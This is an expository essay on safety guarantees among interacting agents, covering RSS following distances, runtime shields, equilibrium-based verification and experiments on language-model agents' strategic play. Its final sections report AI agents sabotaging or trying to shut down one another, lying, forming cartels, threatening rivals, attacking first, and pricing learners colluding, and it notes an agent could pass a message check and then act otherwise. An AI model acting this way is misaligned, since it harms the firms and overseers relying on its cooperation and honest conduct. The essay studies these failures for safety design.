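Certifying a contract does not ensure that every partner keeps its promise. In the ordered column, the rearmost car relies on nobody, so its shield still works if any other fails. When agents rely on each other in a circle, one faulty shield can invalidate every promise in the group. Two firms that certify a contract together therefore need some evidence beyond the certificate that each other's shields are installed and running.

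### A safe following distance for cars

Road traffic is the best-known setting for rules of this kind, because drivers cannot agree on a plan with every stranger they meet. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rules cover following, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. The central one sets the smallest safe gap between a car and the one ahead:

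*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*ᵣ) − *v*𝒇²/(2*b*𝒇)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒇 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b*ᵣ is the least it will brake afterwards, and *b*𝒇 is the most the front car might brake.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² before it responds. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s²:

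- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s.
- It then needs 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 metres to stop.
- The front car stops within 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.
- The required gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The front car's permitted set includes every action except braking harder than 8 m/s². The rear car may do anything while the gap is large enough. If the gap becomes too small, it has one second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more. Every combination of permitted actions is safe, so neither driver has to guess what the other will do. The rear car's guarantee assumes that the front car won't brake harder than its limit, and the rear car's own rule protects the front car.

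Critics often complain that the rule wastes road space. At 20 m/s, a gap of 56.5 metres is nearly three seconds of travel. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,180 of them an hour, well below what busy motorway lanes carry today. Other drivers may also move into the gap. Defenders answer that the distance follows from the assumptions, and that more favourable assumptions would shorten it. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to about 26 metres and the lane could carry about 2,340 cars an hour. RSS forbids drivers to cut in without leaving a safe gap, and requires the car behind to restore its distance afterwards.

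A harder problem is that the guarantee depends on numbers nobody can know exactly. Suppose a wet patch reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8. If the cars start 56.5 metres apart, the gap the formula gives as safe, the rear car hits the stopped front car at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h). Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine how slopes, curves and changing road surfaces affect the formula. They conclude that allowing for the worst conditions may require cars to drive much more cautiously, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible.

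They also show that the formula can miss a collision while the cars are braking, because it compares only the places where they stop. For example, if the rear car always brakes at 8 m/s² or more and the front car never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the formula requires a gap of only 1.25 metres. But in the first second, before the rear car responds, the front car can cover 18 metres while the rear car covers 21, so they collide. Designers can avoid this error by assuming that the front car may brake at least as hard as the rear car will, or by checking the gap at every moment.

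Stating assumptions explicitly, as RSS does, doesn't make the unknown numbers right. The usual defense of RSS is that it improves accountability, because a regulator can dispute and change stated assumptions, whereas those in a learned driving policy are hidden. An industry standard, IEEE 2846, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model for automated vehicles must consider, but doesn't set their values.

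Critics also object that RSS is a theory of blame more than of safety, since a car that follows every rule can still be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this, because a car hemmed in on all sides cannot avoid a collision that someone else causes. They promise only that a compliant car won't cause a collision, and they add a rule that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. If every road user complied and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. On real roads, many drivers don't comply, so the guarantee is only about responsibility. Ordinary testing is needed to measure how often compliant cars crash.

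### Runtime checks on language-model agents

In agents built on language models, the obvious place for a shield is the software that already sits between the model's output and its effects. When a database agent issues the command to take its copy offline, that software can check the date and refuse the command on the wrong night.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes software that compares each message agents send with the rules of their negotiation, and can repair it before it reaches the other agent. The software sits on top of Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in 2025 for agents of different organisations to delegate tasks and negotiate. The protocol specifies how messages travel but does not check whether their content makes sense.

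The experiments covered two models, with 30 negotiations in each condition. With free conversation, one model reached agreement in about 97% of negotiations and the other in 93.3%. A structured protocol raised both rates to 100%, and checking the messages then made the outcomes less variable. The gains in agreement amount to one or two negotiations out of 30, so the results show that such a layer can work but not how much it helps. Most of the improvement in agreement came from the structure, before any checking.

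A check on messages is weaker than a shield on actions, because an agent can send a message that complies with every rule of the protocol, such as "staying online tonight", and then take its copy offline anyway. A check on a single command can fail too, because an agent allowed to run any command can also stop the database by restarting the machine or filling its disk. The firm would have to find and block every such route, or put the check at a point they all pass through.

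## Checking the guarantee when agents have goals of their own

A shield protects the group only while its owner keeps it running, and a firm that would earn more without it has a reason to switch it off. This problem doesn't arise if every agent pursues the group's goal, but agents deployed by different firms usually pursue their own firms' goals. Checking the guarantee therefore requires checking whether every outcome that self-interested agents might reach is safe.

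### The database game with payoffs

Suppose an update is worth 3 to the firm that makes it, and each firm loses 10 in a double outage. If both agents update, each firm's payoff is 3 − 10 = −7. The table gives firm 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 updates | Agent 2 stays online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 updates | −7, −7 | 3, 0 |
| Agent 1 stays online | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Two standard tests check the guarantee. The dominance test removes strictly dominated choices round by round, then checks every combination that remains. Strict dominance is of little use when agents share a pass-or-fail goal, but it can remove many choices when they have separate payoffs. Rational verification instead checks every Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent gains by deviating alone.

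The database game fails the dominance test. Updating is better if the other agent stays online (a payoff of 3 against 0), and staying online is better if the other agent updates (0 against −7). Neither action is dominated, so all four outcomes remain possible, including the double outage.

It also fails rational verification, though less obviously. Two of its equilibria are the safe plans in which only one agent updates, but in a third, both agents choose at random. If agent 2 updates with probability *q*, agent 1 earns an average of 3 − 10*q* by updating and 0 by staying online, which are equal when *q* = 0.3. So it is an equilibrium for each agent to update with probability 0.3. Both copies are then offline on 9% of nights, and no update gets done on 49%. The firms earn nothing on average, just as if they never updated. A tool that checks only equilibria without random choices would miss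 this one and pass the game.

### Why equilibrium needs a reason

Every action that agents use in some Nash equilibrium survives the repeated removal of strictly dominated actions. A game that passes the dominance test therefore passes rational verification, but the reverse is not always true.

The dominance test suits agents that cannot observe each other, because an agent can reject a strictly dominated choice without predicting what the others will do. In later rounds, it must know something about the others' payoffs and reasoning, but it still doesn't have to predict which of their remaining choices they will make. A Nash equilibrium, by contrast, requires each agent's strategy to be the best reply to what the others actually do. Vidal notes in *Learning in Multiagent Systems* that when a game has several equilibria, we don't know which one the agents will choose, if any. The two database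 agents, for example, may each choose a strategy from a different equilibrium.

Anyone who relies on equilibrium should therefore explain how the agents would reach it. A prior agreement is a good explanation, since no firm gains by being the only one to break an equilibrium, while long experience is a weaker one. Vidal describes agents that use fictitious play, where each agent chooses the best reply to how often the others have taken each action so far. Two such agents can fall into a cycle in which they always choose the same action and get the worst possible payoffs.

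The same thing can happen to the database agents. Under fictitious play, each updates if the other has updated on fewer than 30% of past nights. If both update on the first night, their records are identical from then on. They both update again on nights 5 and 8, and on about 30% of nights in the long run. Each updates as often as in the random equilibrium, but they always update on the same nights, so double outages happen on about 30% of nights instead of 9%.

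The random equilibrium also responds oddly to incentives. If only firm 2 has to pay a fee of 2 for each update, agent 2 becomes indifferent about updating when agent 1 updates 10% of the time. In the new equilibrium, agent 1 therefore updates less often, while agent 2 updates exactly as often as before. Real agents seem unlikely to react like this.

### What rational verification can check

*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) describes the task from the point of view of one agent, the leader, whose strategy only has to ensure a property on runs where the other agents pursue their own objectives rationally. For example, suppose firm 1 publicly commits its agent to updating tonight. This plan fails the ordinary ATL check because agent 2 might update too, but it passes rational verification because agent 2 would lose 7 by updating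 and nothing by staying online. But if firm 2 makes the same commitment at the same time, both copies go down.

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a tool for agents whose goals are claims about the run, such as "my copy gets updated infinitely often". Given a model, a goal for each agent and a further claim, EVE checks whether that claim holds on some or on every run that could result from a Nash equilibrium.

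*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) covers agents that want a high average payoff over an endless run. Its method starts with the lowest payoff that the other agents can force on each agent by acting together against it. It then removes the states and joint actions from which some agent could gain by deviating, even if the others punished it this way, and searches the rest for a repeating path with the required property. A designer can use this method to look for an unsafe equilibrium. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

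These equilibria depend on threats, and agents can only punish deviations they detect. If neither firm can tell in practice whether the other kept to the plan, they may be unable to sustain some of the equilibria the tool finds. A designer should check that the model gives each agent only the observations it will actually have.

A positive answer also guarantees nothing if the game has no equilibria, because "every equilibrium is safe" is then trivially true. Subgame-perfect equilibria, which rule out threats that an agent would not want to carry out, may not exist when agents care about average payoffs. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) therefore proposes checking that the property holds against every response that is as rational as possible. For average payoffs, this check belongs to the same complexity class, Δ₂ᵖ, as finding a memoryless plan when agents have private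 observations.

### A fee that makes the rota worth following

The firms can pass the dominance test by changing the payoffs. Suppose the company that hosts both copies charges a fee of 4 for any update made on the other firm's night. On firm 1's nights, the payoffs become:

| | Agent 2 updates | Agent 2 stays online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 updates | −7, −11 | 3, 0 |
| Agent 1 stays online | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

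In round one, agent 2 drops the option of updating, because it would now lose 1 or 11 by updating and nothing by staying online. In round two, agent 1 only has to consider the case where agent 2 stays online, so it updates and earns 3. The only remaining outcome is safe and useful, and no agent pays the fee.

Safety depends only on round one, so it requires only that agent 2 looks after its own firm's interests. The update also needs round two, because agent 1 has to expect agent 2 to stay online. Updating is agent 1's better choice as long as it thinks the chance of agent 2 updating is below 30%. If it thinks the chance is higher, it stays online, and the data go stale but remain reachable.

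Charging both firms the same fee for each update works less well. If the fee is more than 3, both agents always stay online, which is safe but means that neither ever updates. With a fee of 2, there is an equilibrium in which each agent updates with probability 0.1, which makes both double outages and updates rare. The fee of 4 works better because it treats the two agents differently, as a convention does.

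### Payoffs that other firms don't know

Firms rarely know each other's payoffs exactly, but for the fee to ensure safety, the host needs only an upper limit on what an update could be worth to the unscheduled firm. Suppose firm 2 has an urgent security patch that makes tonight's update worth 5. Updating out of turn then earns it 5 − 4 = 1 if agent 1 stays online, so round one no longer removes that choice and the double outage is not ruled out.

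A cautious designer should therefore remove a choice only if it is dominated for every payoff the agent might plausibly have. In this example, the fee must exceed the highest plausible value of an update. The host doesn't need to know how much firm 2 dislikes outages, because the fee deters even a firm that is indifferent to them. But the host should not rely on the firms to report that value, since each has an incentive to understate it to keep the fee low.

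Later rounds require more shared information. Agent 1 must know the fee and the upper limit on firm 2's payoff before it can count on agent 2 staying online.

### Learners that cannot keep prices high

Strict dominance can also predict the behaviour of agents that learn only from experience. Much of the interest in such predictions comes from pricing software. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing sellers that set their prices by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The sellers didn't communicate, and each maximised only its own profit. Yet they usually settled on prices that raised profits about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues later found similar collusion between commercial language models.

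Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, who recount both findings, prove that a large class of learners cannot sustain such prices. In their model, two sellers offer products of equal quality *a* at the same unit cost *c*. In every round, both choose a price from a fixed list at the same moment. Each buyer buys from seller 1, from seller 2 or not at all, and seller 1's share of the buyers is

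*Q*₁ = exp(μ(*a* − *p*₁)) / [exp(μ(*a* − *p*₁)) + exp(μ(*a* − *p*₂)) + exp(μ*a*₀)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices, μ is how strongly buyers react to price, and *a*₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. Seller 1's profit is (*p*₁ − *c*)*Q*₁.

In the standard test case, *a* = 2, *a*₀ = 0, *c* = 1 and μ = 4. The competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) is then about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Each seller earns 0.22 per round if both charge the competitive price and 0.34 if both charge the monopoly price. But a seller whose rival charges 1.92 could earn 0.41 by cutting its own price to about 1.66, so collusion requires each seller not to undercut the other.

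The theorem concerns learners that stop taking actions with a consistently bad record. An action is δ-dominated if one particular alternative would have done better in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every tolerance ε, there is some δ above zero such that it takes δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of any sufficiently long run, whatever the other players do.

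Nisan and Zerah prove that if all players in a finite game are domination-avoiding, the fraction of rounds in which they take an action that repeated strict dominance removes falls to zero over time. Players first abandon actions that some alternative always beats. Once those are rare, actions that did well only against them start to do badly, and players abandon those too. The theorem covers only actions dominated by another single action, not those dominated only by a random mixture of actions.

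In the pricing game, this process removes the highest price first, because the next one down always earns more. It then removes the new highest price for the same reason, and works up from the lowest price in a similar way. If neighbouring prices are at most ε apart and the list extends to both sides of the competitive price, only prices within 2ε of it survive. With prices one cent apart, two domination-avoiding sellers will almost always end up within two cents of the competitive price.

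Many standard methods qualify, including fictitious play and multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more. A learner also qualifies if it keeps a separate record for each of finitely many situations, such as the rival's last price, and avoids dominated actions in each one. In simulations of a million rounds with 15 possible prices, two standard methods settled on the competitive price.

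A better-known condition, having no external regret, is too weak. A learner meets it if no single fixed action would have done better over the whole run. Nisan and Zerah prove that such learners can sustain arbitrarily high prices. As an example of their construction, suppose costs are zero, μ = 1 and every buyer buys from someone, which makes the competitive price 2. Both sellers charge 3 in ten rounds out of eleven and 30 in the other. Each earns about 2.7 per round, but would have earned only about 2.3 by always charging the best fixed price, about 27. So neither seller has any external regret, although both always charge more than the competitive price.

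Internal regret compares actions more finely. It measures how much better a seller would have done by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Replacing 30 with about 27 would have raised the seller's profit in those rounds from 15 to nearly 26. Learners without internal regret correct such mistakes, and Nisan and Zerah prove that all of these learners are domination-avoiding.

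Q-learning is not domination-avoiding, because it takes future rewards into account. It can learn that cutting the price now leads both sellers to compete and earn little, so it passes up the immediate gain. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of their result and expect sufficiently clever agents not to be domination-avoiding. The limitation is serious for agents built on language models, which can plan ahead and don't follow a fixed learning rule that anyone could check.

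The theorem also falls short of a safety guarantee, because it only covers long-run fractions. Learners could cause a double outage on nights 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the fraction of bad nights would still fall to zero. The theorem doesn't help with the original database game either, because no action there is dominated. The fictitious-play agents in that game are domination-avoiding, yet they take down both copies on 30% of nights. If the firms add the fee of 4, and each agent learns separately for its own nights and the other firm's nights, the theorem does imply that the fraction of nights with a double outage falls to zero.

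In other games, the action that learners abandon may be the safe one. If each firm saves money by skipping a backup test no matter what the other firm does, domination-avoiding agents will almost always skip it. Nisan and Zerah note that cooperation between learners would be welcome in settings such as autonomous navigation and network routing.

### Groups that deviate and members that fail

A Nash equilibrium only ensures that no single agent gains by deviating. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes two stronger conditions. A plan is *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* agents can gain by deviating together. It is *t*-immune if no group of up to *t* agents can make the others worse off, whatever those agents do, even if they are broken, hacked or malicious.

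For example, three firms' agents vote on changes to shared software. A sound change is worth 1 to every firm. A harmful change, if it passes, is worth 2 to each firm whose agent approved it and -5 to every other firm. The plan is to approve sound changes and refuse harmful ones.

| Agents that depart from the plan | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Cannot gain or do harm | Cannot gain, but can block a sound change |
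| Two | Can gain by passing a harmful change | Cannot gain, but can block a sound change |
| Result | 1-resilient and 1-immune | 2-resilient but not 1-immune |

Requiring more approvals makes collusion harder, but it also lets a faulty agent block useful work more easily. The designer has to decide which danger is greater, or add more agents.

Researchers also combine the two conditions in different ways. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* informally calls a plan (*k*, *t*)-robust if it is both *k*-resilient and *t*-immune. *Gamu Blue* (2024), which presents a tool for checking such equilibria, requires that no group of *k* agents can gain, whatever *t* other agents do at the same time. With three agents and two required approvals, the plan meets the first definition for *k* = *t* = 1 but not the second, stricter one, because if a faulty agent approves a harmful change, one more agent can pass it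 and gain 2. Four agents and three required approvals would meet the stricter definition. In this example, meeting it takes at least *k* + 2*t* + 1 agents. The stricter definition seems right for safety, since a fault and a conspiracy can happen at the same time.

The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* argues that members of a deviating group will probably communicate, and defines resilience in a version of the game where agents can exchange messages freely. A safety check should therefore assume that deviating agents can talk to each other while agents following the plan cannot.

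The survey also suggests treating malicious agents as rational agents whose preferences nobody else knows. The fee of 4 deters any firm that gains nothing from outages, but it wouldn't deter one that earned 15 from a double outage. The rota is not 1-immune, because a faulty agent can update out of turn and take down the data. A third copy that always stays online would fix this, because neither agent could then make the data unreachable.

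*Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) extends both conditions to games played over time. It also lets a designer specify how much loss the other agents may suffer, so a plan could tolerate a short delay but not an outage. For protocols between agents that don't trust each other, Brice recommends a different condition called a strong secure equilibrium, in which no group can harm another agent without also harming at least one of its own members. The voting plan with three approvals satisfies this, because an agent that blocks a sound change also makes its own firm lose 1. This is reassuring if the agents are selfish, but not if one is faulty.

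### Coalitions that also care about long-run payoffs

Firms that run agents for months may accept a bad night if the average is good. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) adds such averages to ATL\*. Its new formula is true when a coalition has one joint plan that both satisfies a claim about the run and keeps certain average payoffs above given limits, whatever outsiders do. As with safety and usefulness, a coalition may be able to secure each part separately but not both together.

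In Najib's example, two robots carry pallets from a left or a right loading bay. They must choose the same bay, and other traffic may block the aisle. A delivery earns 4 for the production line it serves, and a failed attempt subtracts 1 from both lines. If traffic blocks every first attempt and the robots alternate between the bays, a full cycle takes six steps and earns each line 4 − 2 = 2, an average of 1/3 per step. Serving only the left bay would raise the left line's average to 1 but lower the right line's to −1/3. Najib shows that no plan can guarantee both lines more than 1/3. The robots also need memory, because a plan based only on their current position cannot ensure that both bays keep getting served.

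Analysts can use the logic to look for profitable deviations by groups. An outcome is in the core if no group has an alternative that makes all its members better off whatever everyone else does. In the repeated database game, the rota earns each firm 1.5 a night on average. If double outages took up a lasting share of nights, the firms would earn less than 3 a night in total. Some schedule of single updates would then make both firms better off, so the outcome would not be in the core.

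However, a double outage on the first night doesn't change any long-run average, so the core still includes unsafe runs. A designer therefore has to state safety as a separate requirement, which Najib's formula allows. The core can also be empty when agents care about average payoffs, and then it gives no prediction.

Checking a formula with one average payoff takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as it does for ATL\*. It is an open question whether a computer can always check formulas with several averages when plans may use unlimited memory. The method assumes that everyone sees the full state and that neither the agents nor the environment act at random. Like ATL, it also assumes that the coalition settles on a single joint plan.

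### Learning strategies for separate goals

All the checks so far need a model of the environment. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies agents that have to learn by trial and error instead. Each agent has its own goal and a required success rate, such as "avoid every collision in at least 80% of episodes". An automaton tracks the agent's progress and rewards the agent at the end of the episode if it succeeded.

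After training, the researchers fix the agents' strategies and run new episodes to estimate how often each agent meets its goal. They then retrain one agent at a time against the others' fixed strategies and measure how much it improves. If no agent improves much, the strategies are probably close to an equilibrium, but limited retraining cannot prove this because it may miss a better strategy.

They tried this on eight tasks and reported the success rate of the most successful agent in each, which was above 90% in six tasks, 82% in a harvesting game and 50% in a coin-collecting game. The harvesting strategies were not stable, since retraining raised the agents' success rates by a combined 21 percentage points. In one pursuit task, a guard had to catch an intruder in at least 30% of episodes, but at any near-equilibrium of that environment it could do so in at most about 18%, so no amount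 of training would have helped.

Even when every test run succeeds, the true success rate remains considerably uncertain. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the method's 95% confidence interval for that rate starts at 95.7%. Raising this lower bound to 99.9% would take about 1.8 million episodes without a failure, although a statistical method designed for records with no failures would need only a few thousand.

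These estimates also apply only to agents using the strategies that were tested together. If two firms train their agents separately, each agent may learn its part of a different equilibrium. Adalat and colleagues face a version of this problem within a single training run. They prove that one of their learning methods converges to an equilibrium, but only if small errors in estimated payoffs don't cause large changes in the payoffs of the equilibrium the method selects.

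## Testing whether AI agents behave as the guarantee assumes

Designers can write learning rules that provably avoid dominated choices. Because nobody writes the rules by which a language model chooses, only experiments can show whether language-model agents avoid dominated choices, work out their roles without exchanging messages, and keep to a shared goal. The results go out of date quickly because developers replace their models every few months.

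### Whether agents avoid dominated choices

The simplest games have two players who each choose between two actions. There are 144 such games if each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) gave all 144 to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS and two versions of Qwen2.5. They then compared each choice with the one game theory recommends.

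The four models made the recommended choice 71% to 89% of the time. They all did best when both players had a dominant action, and did worse as the games required more steps of reasoning. People who played the same games showed a similar decline. GPT-OSS, the only one of the four that reasons at length before answering, stayed close to perfect in the games solvable by dominance.

The other three models mostly picked the action that would earn more against a partner choosing at random. Picking this way is enough for one round of elimination, because a dominated action earns less on average against such a partner, but it isn't enough for a second round. In the backup-key example, two agents that stop after the first round can still fail.

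Ferraz and colleagues could also read from a model's internal activity which action its own payoffs favoured, but not which action the other player's payoffs favoured. This may be one reason later rounds are harder, since they depend on which actions the other player has reason to drop. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a similar limit for agents that learn only from their own rewards. Such an agent can discover the first round from experience, because a dominated action earns less against every partner it has met, but it has to reason about the other agent's incentives to work out the second. The learners in the pricing theorem get further only because their rivals gradually stop taking their own worst actions.

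Dominance is strict in all 144 games. Agents with a shared pass-or-fail goal must rely on weak dominance, where the inferior choice usually does just as well. Albayaydh and Zhao tested weak dominance with an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the item is worth 100 to a bidder, a bid of 95 gives the same result as a bid of 100 unless the highest rival bid is between the two. In that case, the lower bid loses an item the bidder could have bought for less than its value. Bidding the true value is therefore weakly dominant.

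Of the two models tested, one bid its exact value in all 30 runs of the auction. The other came close but bid its exact value in only one of its 30 runs. An auction designer who assumed truthful bidding would have been right about only the first model.

The best current systems make few mistakes in one-off choices. *GENSTRAT* (2026) measures how often a model picks an action with zero regret, meaning no other action would have done better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so 99% of the time, while most other frontier models did so 87% to 95% of the time on the hardest games. Regret differs from dominance, so these figures only suggest how often such models would avoid dominated choices.

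Two other results suggest that these skills may have limits. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tested models on games with twelve actions per player that reduce to three when dominated actions are repeatedly removed. A fine-tuned model succeeded in about 95% of cases, but the same model without that training failed. An agent that understands a game also may not act on its understanding. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 mini. In 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% of trials with three, the model would have had a higher expected payoff if it had acted on its own stated beliefs about its opponent.

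### How many rounds of reasoning agents complete

If a guarantee depends on agents completing several rounds of reasoning, it requires evidence of how many steps they take as well as how accurate they are. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) measures the number of steps with games in which each extra step of reasoning leads to a different action. In one game, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on, so the request shows how many steps the player took.

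The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro on four such games, which required one to ten steps. They either told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned or had it work this out from 30 of the opponent's past actions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models. The last column covers opponents whose past play was fairly consistent.

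| Game | Told the opponent's depth | Inferred it from past play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet had the lowest score in every game when told the opponent's depth. It usually computed each best reply correctly but stopped one step too early when the task required more than four steps. Stopping one step early can break a guarantee. For example, the backup-key agents need seven rounds when they choose among eight hours. If both stop after six, four combinations remain, and one of them fails.

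Exact depth matters less for elimination than for these games, because an agent that drops dominated choices only needs its partner to have completed at least the earlier rounds. But the last column shows that agents can badly misjudge whether their partner has done so. Two firms that rely on several rounds should therefore tell each agent how its partner will reason, and test both agents with those instructions.

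People also find this kind of reasoning difficult. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, asked 802 people to imagine that they and a colleague arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best by meeting in the canteen. Otherwise both must go to their offices. They incur a heavy penalty if they go to different places.

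Going to the canteen at 8:50 is risky, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to the office. Going at 8:40 is then risky too, because the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and go to the office to avoid that risk. The same argument applies at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10. At 8:10, each player knows that both are early, knows that the other knows it, and so on for a few more levels. But it is never common knowledge, so the only safe plan is for both always to go to the office.

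That plan guaranteed each player $9.80 of an initial $10 bonus. The 680 people who played for money kept $2.36 on average, and more than half lost everything. Fewer than 4% of all participants recognised afterwards that no arrival time makes the canteen safe, and 89% said that at 8:10 it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Students on a course about multi-agent systems made the same mistake. So when a plan depends on what agents know about each other, an engineer's judgement that it is obviously safe is weak evidence.

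### Whether agents coordinate without messages

When several safe plans remain, agents may try to choose a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier study of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main task, two players win only if they choose the same option. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. With five options, a score of 2.5 means that players match half the time.

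On the Nottingham questions, Llama models playing among themselves scored 2.50, Qwen models 2.14 and people 2.18. But people did clearly better when the comparison combined models from different developers. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family coordinate more easily because their answers vary less.

Some of the failures were on simple questions. When people had to choose the same prize as a partner from champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, they mostly chose money and matched about 87% of the time. The models often chose chocolate and matched about 54% of the time. On a question about years, people favoured 2000, while many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then took the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the order.

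The database agents have the opposite task, since they need to choose different actions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of task in about 53,000 one-off games without communication. They told each of 13 models that the other players were copies of itself. A score of 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the result of the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy.

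Most models scored above zero when they had to match. When they had to differ, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, because the copies kept making the same choice. For the database agents, a score of −0.5 would mean that exactly one update ran on only a quarter of nights, which is worse than tossing coins.

The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different actions. When there are two actions, two separate agents that follow the same strategy can choose differently at most half the time, so something must have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that no player index broke the tie, but their procedure queries the copies as Players 1 and 2, so the models may have used those roles. A firm should not expect the same success unless its agents also have distinct roles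 that both know.

Larger groups did worse. In games between two teams of two or three agents each, with three actions to choose from, nearly all the open-weight models scored below zero in nearly every type of game. The researchers left the commercial models out of these games because of the cost, so those models' success in pairs is weak evidence of how they would do in groups.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares mixed teams with teams of identical models on longer tasks where the agents can communicate. All six mixed teams coordinated less well, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although they mostly did better on the rest of the task. The difference is small and most teams played only ten runs, but it is in the same direction as the focal-point results. Two firms that use different models should test those models together, because each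 model's results with copies of itself probably overstate how well the two will coordinate.

### Whether agents keep to a shared goal under pressure

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, May 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they could gain by attacking first. In each period, every agent chooses to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes are attacking while the other holds back, both holding back, both attacking, and holding back while the other attacks.

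The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a version of Claude Sonnet and a version of Gemini. Each played copies of itself 20 times in each of four conditions, for 320 games in total. Every game lasted at most ten periods, but the agents knew this in only one condition.

| Condition | Games with an attack, all models | Games with an attack, Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0% |
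| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 30% |
| Two agents, known length | 100% | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% | 0% |

Sonnet never attacked in 20 games under the basic condition, so it would have passed a test that used only that condition. When it knew when the game would end, it attacked in every game. Several agents reasoned backwards from the last period, when restraint no longer brings any benefit, and concluded that they should attack immediately. Contracts between firms also have end dates, so a test of restraint should include agents that know when their interaction will end.

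Messages helped less than one would think from the totals. The number of games in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, but the number with a single attacker rose from 25 to 27. In the message condition, 33 of the 34 attacks came in the first period, before either agent could read anything from the other. So most of the improvement seems to have come from agents expecting to communicate, and little from what they wrote.

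These agents had their own payoffs, so the study doesn't directly test whether agents abandon a shared goal. Attacking is the strictly dominant choice in a single period. By attacking, an agent could therefore do well on a test of whether it picks dominant choices and badly on a test of restraint, so a good result on one test doesn't imply a good result on the other.

Anderson describes an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, whose setup is closer to that of agents working for different firms. Claude agents shared a codebase but had slightly different instructions about which programming language to convert it to. They often tried to stop or shut down one another, and some resorted to sabotage. Two database agents could face a similar conflict if their owners disagree about which copy should be fresh, even though both owners want the data to stay online.

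Training can also change how agents treat each other from one version to the next. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the relevant training out of Claude Opus 4.8. So evidence that one version keeps to a shared goal doesn't show that the next one will.

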